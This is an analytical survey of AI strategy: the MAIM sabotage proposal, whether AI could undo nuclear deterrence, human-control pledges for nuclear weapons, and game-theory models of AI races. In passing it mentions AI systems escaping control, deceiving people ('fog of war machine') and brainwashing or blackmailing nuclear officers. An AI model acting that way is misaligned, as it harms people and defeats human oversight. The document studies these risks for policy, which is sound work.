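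Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can drop the comparison with nuclear deterrence, but then they cannot use the long nuclear peace as evidence that MAIM would work. They would need to show that threats of pre-emption can keep the peace without a secure ability to retaliate.

### What would trigger an attack

Wildeford and Delaney object that nothing in the development of superintelligence is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, because a country could advance through many small steps, none of which would justify a war. Strategists call this "salami slicing".

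In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, explains why the steps are hard to tell apart. He notes that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that wants a better programming assistant will probably also get a better AI researcher. Engineers can also add to a model's abilities after training by giving it new tools, and developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software. Abecassis also worries that a country could move very quickly from an acceptable use, such as writing software automatically, to a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

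Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be recognisable. They agree that "AGI" is too vague a threshold, but they do not think deterrence requires a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and apparently no rival wants to test the threshold. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft and drones, which would probably intrude more often if Russia were certain that NATO would never shoot them down.

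But Russia loses little by keeping a drone farther from the border. A country that stays well away from an uncertain limit on AI research gives up progress it believes its safety depends on, so it has a strong reason to go as close as it can. The limit is also harder to recognise because companies are already moving towards it. Rendall and colleagues think the crucial role of AI coding agents in building new AI systems is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. Governments would have to decide at what point in this gradual process ordinary engineering became a cause for war.

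Abecassis would put the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily and would have more time to react. But the policy would then prevent advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier thresholds if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, but they would rely on new inspection arrangements to enforce them.

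### Whether rivals could see it coming

Even a clear threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the fullest statement of this problem, and it appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. It distinguishes two errors. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new model design and let China win the race. A state that missed a real threat could lose its independence, so a fearful government would be inclined to attack on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

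Arnold adds that trying to monitor rivals more closely could make matters worse. A spy who can monitor a laboratory can probably also steal from it, so the laboratory's government has reason to treat the spying as hostile. Fear of sabotage also gives a state more reason to conceal its progress or spread false information about it.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor, but they are an unreliable guide to a rival's AI capabilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than leading American ones. DeepSeek attributed this partly to better algorithms, which satellite images can't show.

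AI-driven research would make this problem worse. A company could begin a recursion in a data centre it already owned by switching computers from serving customers to doing research, which would not visibly change the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests watching what a developer's scientists are doing, but this will reveal less as AI systems take over their work. Time might also be short. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between its start and superintelligence. Over several months, spies would have repeated opportunities to notice a recursion, particularly as thousands of AI systems doing research would use a great deal of computing power. A recursion that took only a few weeks might finish before analysts agreed on what they were seeing.

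Dispersed computing would remove the most visible sign of a rival's AI development. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers might learn to train models across many ordinary sites, or build hidden ones. The defender who commented on their article replied that states which valued mutual vulnerability could agree to keep their computing centralised and disclose its location. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI-assisted verification will help once development relies less on concentrated hardware, but AI Frontiers notes that these tools do not exist yet and may come too late. Delaney judges that computing is still very centralised. Rivals can therefore watch one another best now, and may see less as the technology becomes more dangerous.

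Inspection would help with most of these difficulties, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand it. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it could detect them only if its rival had already accepted inspection. The state could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but that would be blackmail, which states have reason to resist.

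Hendrycks and Khoja reply that both sides would prefer mutual visibility to an opaque race that each treated as a national emergency. This explains why governments might agree to inspection, but not how they would deter each other before they agreed. Poor visibility is dangerous in any race, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it is more dangerous when both governments have announced that they will attack based on what they see. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

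### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined country. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good copy. A computer worm might destroy hardware, as Stuxnet did in Iran, but Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware varies from site to site and belongs to different companies, and operators could turn off the power before a worm spread far. It would also be hard to hit enough targets with missiles. According to Mazarr's summary of the RAND commentary, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

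Other writers give more weight to the laboratories' vulnerability. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, write that sabotage or a missile could plausibly halt work at a particular data centre almost at once. They also report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means being able to withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

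Poor security also makes theft possible. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts stealing a model as a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less likely than a missile strike to start a war, but it leaves two governments with a powerful system instead of one, which does not help if the system is misaligned.

Delaney mentions a subtler method: hiding malicious code in a rival's model, or merely claiming to have done so. The rival might then be afraid to use the model for military planning or weapons research, and would lose much of what it had hoped to gain from being first. Making such a claim takes almost no effort, although a rival that had heard several false ones might stop believing them.

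Sabotage would therefore probably delay a project without ending it, and the critics say delay is not enough to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it has little to lose by continuing. Abecassis adds that the threat of a few months' delay would hardly discourage a government that expected to win permanent security. A rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks outside the AI industry. That would turn MAIM from deterrence by denial, which makes the project look futile, into deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation.

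Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state that refused to stop. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If saboteurs mainly targeted especially risky methods, such as a recursion, the state might choose safer ones. If it fortified its laboratories while rejecting negotiations and inspection, its rivals would have ample proof that it was belligerent.

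The claim about proof is the weakest of these. A state might fortify its laboratories because it wants to dominate others or because others have threatened to attack the laboratories, and outsiders could not tell which. Britain and Germany had the same difficulty interpreting each other's fleets. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing American AI infrastructure to keep the peace, but under MAIM a Chinese analyst could easily interpret that as preparation for a bid for dominance.

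### Who did it, and what happens next

MAD requires attribution because a country has to know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney point out that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and conclude that this would weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody finds out who was responsible.

A saboteur who only wants to break something can stay anonymous. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a warning is hard to interpret if nobody knows who sent it. Engineers might mistake the sabotage of a training run for a software fault, or the United States might blame China for a Russian operation. A government would have to choose between keeping an attack deniable and making its warning clear.

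Wildeford and Delaney consider retaliation the most serious problem, because a threat of sabotage is weak if a counter-threat can deter the saboteur. The first Trump administration declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on American soil would be even more provocative. China's leaders could reasonably decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Delaney notes that an attack on a data centre might look more aggressive than the attacker intended, because data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces.

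The United States could encourage such caution by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without agreed thresholds. The strategy would also preserve the chance of an outright American victory, which some people in Washington may not want to give up.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence. In their view, the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence, and building such a system could count as an act of war. They admit that few people see it this way now, but they expect opinion to change, as it did with MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

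Opinion would have to change a lot for missile strikes but hardly at all for hacking, which states already do to each other routinely. This is a problem for MAIM because a government can most credibly threaten mild attacks, which a determined rival could probably survive. The rival would expect a nuclear power to hold back from the stronger attacks that might stop a project.

### How long the threat would last

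Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to a more stable arrangement with reliable verification. They do not claim that it could last as long as MAD has. Delaney also considers verification crucial. Without it, each government would suspect the other of planning a secret breakout and would be tempted to go first.

The RAND researchers have developed a rival approach. Mazarr argues that MAIM is designed for a world that is unlikely to exist. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment would bring a decisive advantage. Under his proposed "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Above all, they would make their AI industries and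 societies hard to cripple by dispersing data centres, strengthening cybersecurity and better protecting essential services.

One of Mazarr's co-authors on the original commentary has proposed something similar. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, however it unfolds, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

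These proposals conflict with MAIM over whether to protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave them exposed to deter any country from bidding for dominance, while the RAND researchers would protect them so that no country is tempted to attack. If progress is gradual, leaving data centres exposed invites a war over an advantage that would never have been decisive. Under Mazarr's plan, a country that is falling behind would have to keep its promise even if sudden progress were making its rival unbeatable. Mazarr recognises that beliefs matter as much as reality here and that a single clear threshold would change the situation, but he says neither government appears to expect one so far.

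### When sabotage would be rational

Delaney has used his own judgement to estimate how likely MAIM is to slow AI development if the United States leads. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He considers each step more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 25 per cent.

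The decision is harder for a state that expects sabotage to gain it less than six months. Suppose, for illustration, that the state is 60 per cent sure its rival will reach superintelligence in six months, and believes sabotage would delay this by three months. These beliefs alone are not enough to justify an attack, because the state must also have views on four other matters.

A state considering sabotage must think that its rival's success would be disastrous, either because the rival would dominate it or because the system would escape control. It might put that chance at 80 per cent, and the chance that the sabotage would succeed at 70 per cent. It might also see a 25 per cent chance that three extra months would prevent the disaster, perhaps by letting it catch up, steal the model or negotiate an agreement. On these figures, the probability that the attack would avert a disaster is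 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25, or 8.4 per cent.

Finally, the state has to weigh this against the risk that sabotage would start a nuclear war. If the state considers nuclear war and the rival's success equally bad, sabotage makes sense only if it adds less than 8.4 percentage points to the risk of war. If the state considers war twice as bad, the limit is 4.2 percentage points.

| Chance that three extra months would prevent the disaster | Highest acceptable risk of war, if war is equally bad | Highest acceptable risk of war, if war is twice as bad |
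|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 8.4% |

The top row is the most important. If the state can do nothing useful with the three months, it will face the same disaster in nine months instead of six, so no risk of war is worth taking. It could hold its rival in place by attacking every three months, but if each attack carried a 5 per cent risk of war, the risk from four attacks in a year would be about 19 per cent.

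The state must also have a reason to attack now. If an attack at any time before the rival finished would gain three months, the state would do better to wait, because by the fifth month it would probably be much more than 60 per cent certain. An early attack makes sense only if the rival might finish ahead of schedule or might soon put its laboratories out of reach, and the state is more likely to fear both when it cannot see the rival's progress clearly.

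The threat is credible only if the rival believes that the state sees things this way. Suppose both sides put the risk of war at 5 per cent and think war would be as bad as the rival's success. A state that gives the delay a 25 per cent chance of preventing disaster would attack, because the expected benefit (8.4) exceeds the expected harm from war (5). A state that gives it a 10 per cent chance would be bluffing, because the expected benefit is only 3.4. The rival cannot see the other government's estimate, so it cannot be sure which kind of state it faces.

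Even a credible threat might not make the rival stop. Suppose the rival values victory at 1 and puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent. It is certain that sabotage will follow if it continues, and expects the sabotage to work 70 per cent of the time. It expects successful sabotage to prevent a quarter of the victories it would otherwise win, which lowers its chance of winning to 49.5 per cent. If it counts a war as a loss of 1, a 5 per cent risk of war reduces the value of continuing to about 0.445. Giving up alone is worth 0, so the rival continues, as Rehman and colleagues predicted.

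The result changes if the two countries can agree to slow down together. Suppose such an agreement would be worth 0.5 to the rival. The rival would refuse it without the threat of sabotage, because racing is worth 0.6, but would accept it under the threat, which lowers the value of racing to 0.445. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage can be useful even if it only causes delay. But the agreement is worth 0.5 only if the rival can check that the other side is keeping it. If fear of cheating lowered that value below 0.445, the rival would keep racing and accept the sabotage.

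## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A country losing the AI race has much less reason to sabotage the leader's project if it will still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after the project succeeds.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that the survival of nuclear deterrence matters more than who develops AGI. In their view, if retaliation remains possible, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world. It could still win proxy wars and conventional fights in places like the South China Sea, where nobody would credibly threaten nuclear war. If America lost the race, it would therefore lose much of its power abroad but could still defend its own territory. If AI makes retaliation impossible, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries that expect to lose their deterrent will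 take desperate risks to keep it.

James Fearon, whose work on the commitment problem explains why a declining state might attack early, doubts that AI will make retaliation impossible. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion. By the same logic, a country with superb drones or enormous wealth from AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear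 powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying almost all of its rival's weapons, stopping almost all of them in flight, or preventing anyone from firing them. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is smaller. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States.

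### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of a "transparent ocean" in which they could no longer hide. To find them, an AI system would have to pick out faint traces, such as engine noise, in data from many sensors. It would then have to track every submarine at once and guide a weapon to each before any could fire.

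Goldstein and Salib point out that physics limits how much usable information passes through churning seawater. Better software can get more out of a recording, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. An attacker could make up for this by putting sensors closer together, but it would have to build them, spread them across whole oceans and keep them working, and the defender might notice.

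The defender could make its submarines quieter, vary their routes at random and send out decoys that imitate them. Fearon also relays a suggestion from a colleague, Andrew Lim, to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. These lakes are much smaller than an ocean, but an enemy's submarine hunters cannot get into them.

An attacker also needs to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each submarine's fate is independent of the others', the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one submarine survives and could retaliate. The submarines that McNamara counted in 1967 carried sixteen missile launchers each, so one would be more than enough to retaliate. To cut the chance of retaliation to 1 per cent, the attacker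 would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. If the defender also had 50 mobile missile launchers, and each submarine and launcher still had a 5 per cent chance of surviving, the attacker's chance of destroying all 60 would fall below 5 per cent.

Assuming independence favours the defender, though. Submarines of one class share a design, and all rely on the same communications to receive orders. An attacker that found a way to jam or corrupt those communications might put all ten out of action together. In every row of the table below, each submarine has a 95 per cent chance of being out of action, but a shared weakness accounts for more of that chance with each successive row.

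| Chance that a shared weakness disables all ten | Chance of stopping each submarine otherwise | Chance that all ten are out of action | Chance that at least one can retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% | 75% | 81% | 19% |
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 5% |

A defender would badly misjudge its safety if it used the first row when its forces belonged in the third. The attacker also faces more risk than the last column shows, because its failures get worse too. In the bottom row, all ten submarines survive if the shared weakness turns out not to exist.

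The example also counts a submarine that has lost contact as sunk. A government can keep such a submarine able to retaliate by giving its crew orders in advance. British prime ministers do this in handwritten letters kept aboard the country's missile submarines.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles and avoid destruction by moving and hiding. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might be able to pinpoint all of them. To do so, AI would have to combine satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other evidence into one reliable picture, a task called sensor fusion. AI is well suited to much of this work, which for a large country involves more images than any human staff could examine closely.

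A mobile missile launcher in a tunnel does not appear in any image, and a sighting soon goes out of date. If a weapon takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, although the roads would narrow the search. The attacker could fire from closer range or redirect its weapons in flight, but then its sensors and communications would have to keep working throughout the attack.

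Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib say he could be right but are unsure. Drones already near the weapons could reach them quickly, but the attacker would first have to manufacture the drones and get them deep into a hostile country unnoticed.

The defender can build decoys and move its launchers at random. If it has 50 launchers and 200 convincing decoys, the attacker has 250 targets to hit. Fearon observes that if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no computer, however intelligent, can work out the choice before the general acts on it, because it lacks the information.

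Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), in which Edward Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that AI could not solve the sensor-fusion problems in a disarming strike. For some problems, the calculations grow so quickly with the number of objects involved that no computer could finish them, and Geist thinks sensor fusion may be one of these problems, even for a quantum computer. In a 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Geist and Alvin Moon offer a preliminary framework for identifying the limits that computational complexity and the laws of physics place on computers.

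Complexity results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. An approximate solution might be enough for an attacker, and a general proof cannot show how well it would work against a particular country's launchers on its roads. The attacker's lack of information is a firmer limit, but only while the defender hides its launchers well. AI should also help the defender hide them, for example by designing better decoys.

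### Stopping missiles in flight

A missile defence good enough to block retaliation would have to detect every launch, tell warheads from decoys, predict the warheads' paths and get an interceptor to each one within minutes. AI could speed up the calculations, but the interceptors would still have to be fast and numerous enough. Fearon thinks the physical and engineering obstacles are even greater for missile defence than for a disarming first strike.

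The same arithmetic applies to the defence as to the submarine hunter. If the defence stopped each warhead with probability 0.95, independently, it would stop all of a hundred warheads less than 1 per cent of the time, and on average five would get through. But if a first strike had reduced the hundred warheads to ten, the chance of stopping them all would rise to 60 per cent. A fairly good first strike combined with a fairly good defence is therefore much more dangerous than either alone.

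The country facing such a defence could build more missiles and cheap decoys. It could also use hypersonic missiles or orbital bombardment systems, whose weapons travel partway around the Earth and can change course unpredictably. If it feared that AI would take over its missiles' guidance in flight, it could program them before launch to accept no further instructions, though Fearon concedes that this would be dangerous.

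Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. Fearon suggests that a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into a country, as smugglers already do with huge quantities of drugs despite strong efforts to stop them, or release uncrewed underwater vehicles near major ports. Russia is already looking for ways around missile defences. It is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defence after the United States left the treaty limiting such systems. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, also includes nuclear-powered cruise missiles and a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon among these Russian efforts.

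Such weapons would keep the winner of an AI race vulnerable, but they would carry serious risks. A bomb hidden near a foreign city is harder to guard than one in a silo. If the other side found it during a crisis, it would look like the start of a surprise attack.

### Disrupting command and control

Command and control is the system of people, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. An attacker that disabled it could prevent retaliation, at least for a while, without destroying any missiles.

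Goldstein and Salib think the weapons themselves would be hard to hack, because they are simple by modern standards and not connected to any network. The systems that transmit launch orders and the people who give those orders are likelier targets. As far as the public knows, only the president can order an American nuclear launch. If AI-guided drones killed the president, the country might be less able to respond until it was clear who was in command. Like the shared weaknesses in the table, this one affects bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.

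Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping, which means keeping a system physically separate from outside networks. Some links must use radio, such as those to submarines on patrol, and for these he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. He thinks there is probably a clever way to make those links impenetrable, but this is an educated guess, and air gaps have been breached before. The Stuxnet worm probably reached Iran's isolated centrifuges on a USB drive that somebody carried in. Fearon also admits that he does not know what could be done about an AI system able to brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge.

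His better argument is that the damage would be temporary. The defender could fire once it restored its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Destroying the weapons would still require finding the submarines and launchers. A defender could also give more people the authority to launch, as Goldstein and Salib mention, but then more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

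Attacks on command and control seem to depend less on new hardware than the other proposed methods do, and they could affect every weapon at once. They are therefore the most likely way for a sudden lead in AI to weaken deterrence.

### Could an attacker be confident?

A leader considering a disarming strike would need to know how likely it was to work, and Fearon does not see how even AGI could provide a reliable estimate. The attack would involve thousands of steps, all relying on equipment or people that might fail, and nobody could rehearse all of it against the real enemy. An AI system could run simulations, but nobody could check their assumptions against experience, whereas operators of a national air traffic system can learn from every day's flights. The leader would also have to consider whether the enemy had already broken into the attacker's computers.

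Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise a broader concern in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they include "unknown unknowns" among the superweapons that AI might produce. States cannot plan specific countermeasures to a weapon that nobody has thought of.

Fearon calls this kind of reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if we can credit AI with any ability the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. Goldstein and Salib, who are closer to the middle, think the most common mistake in the debate is underrating AI, and the second most common is imagining godlike systems for which nothing is too difficult.

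Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

A failure of imagination is poor evidence of safety. But gorillas never had a weapon that could destroy human cities, and they could not prepare. A nuclear power worried about AI needs only one of its many ways of retaliating to work, so its rival has to block them all. New weapons also take time to build, and the defender may notice and adapt. Fearon's argument is strongest for the first years after AGI and when the threatened government responds quickly. It is weaker against a superintelligence that already controls a large industrial base, or against a method that leaves no trace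 until someone uses it.

Fearon also says AI could have a smaller effect, making a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed against forces that have not yet adapted. How long this advantage lasted would depend as much on politics and organisation as on technology, and the arms race that restored the balance could itself be dangerous.

### Launching for fear of being disarmed

A government might wrongly believe that its forces were vulnerable. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that such a belief could lead a state to strike first. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

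The belief would matter most when a government received warning of an attack. A government that expected to lose its weapons might adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack, without waiting for an explosion to confirm that the attack is real.

Suppose that on each day of a severe crisis there is a 1 per cent chance of a real attack. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the days without one, so only one alarm in three is real. A government that launched on every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake two times out of three, even if the rival's AI could never have found its submarines.

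AI could make alarms harder to judge. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention a "fog of war machine", an AI system that would cause confusion through elaborate deceptions. An accident could have a similar effect. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned that an AI system which interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

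### The "dead hand"

A government that fears losing its leaders or communications can also arrange for its weapons to fire without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, known as Perimeter or the "dead hand". By most accounts it was only partly automatic. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would send firing orders to the remaining missiles.

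One argument for such a system is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. The danger is that a failure could trigger a launch. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible version that would launch a country's arsenal automatically unless somebody cancelled the launch with a coded message at regular intervals. A breakdown in communications, which would keep an ordinary nuclear force from launching, would set this one off. They also imagine a weaker state threatening to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory to cause a nuclear winter. No missile defence could prevent that, and the state would be threatening itself along with everyone else.

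Rendall and colleagues think automated decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They do not rule out that AI could make such decisions more rationally than people. But AI short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and adversaries can manipulate today's systems with cleverly designed inputs.

### The human-control statement

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in Mint that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. China was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan thinks the statement mattered because it showed the two countries could manage a danger together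 while competing.

The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects later statements in which both countries repeat the principle in their own words. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

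The American version is broader than the joint statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it. If an AI system wrongly reports an attack and a president orders retaliation five minutes later, the joint statement has still been followed, because a human made the decision. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) makes this objection and proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents in civil nuclear power. This would direct attention to the whole system, including its sensors. The probability would be difficult to work out because, as Fearon argues about a first strike, nobody can test the system in the conditions that matter.

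In 2026 the principle was still mostly a verbal commitment. In July, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), after Xi and Trump met in Washington in September, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that AI must remain under human control, and the United States announced in its own account a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither measure included a way to enforce or verify it.

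Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. The declaration they issued, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, the leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue, and that Trump said he and Xi had separately agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

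More specific proposals come from outside government. In the recommendations that The Straits Times describes, Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Without a shared definition, he warns, both could use the same words to justify very different amounts of automation.

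## What formal models of an AI race imply

A nuclear war would devastate the country that started it, and fear of that outcome has helped keep the nuclear powers from attacking each other. A misaligned superintelligence could be just as disastrous for the country that built it, so the same fear might slow a race to build one. Researchers have examined this idea with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They describe a race with a few numbers, such as the value of winning and the chance of disaster, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could gain by changing only its own.

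Formal models of an AI race differ on whether the prospect of a shared catastrophe would restrain the competitors. Most of the difference is over what a competitor thinks its rival would do if the competitor waited.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

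In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that an AI race could revive this attitude, which they see in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

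Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A laboratory can know what staff and computers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain, seε/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives s = µ/(en), or total safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if safety is total.

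More teams and more enmity raise the chance of disaster. A higher µ lowers it, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. The table gives this chance when µ is 1, using the paper's formulas for three states of knowledge.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
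| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, a result that surprised them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are known, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is how strongly teams object to a rival winning, so the race is more dangerous when the lead is small. This formalizes Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves room for safety work, although the size of the lead in the model is a matter of luck.

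These patterns have exceptions. In the table, full openness is safer than private knowledge at an enmity of 0.5. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1.3 per cent for five, because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

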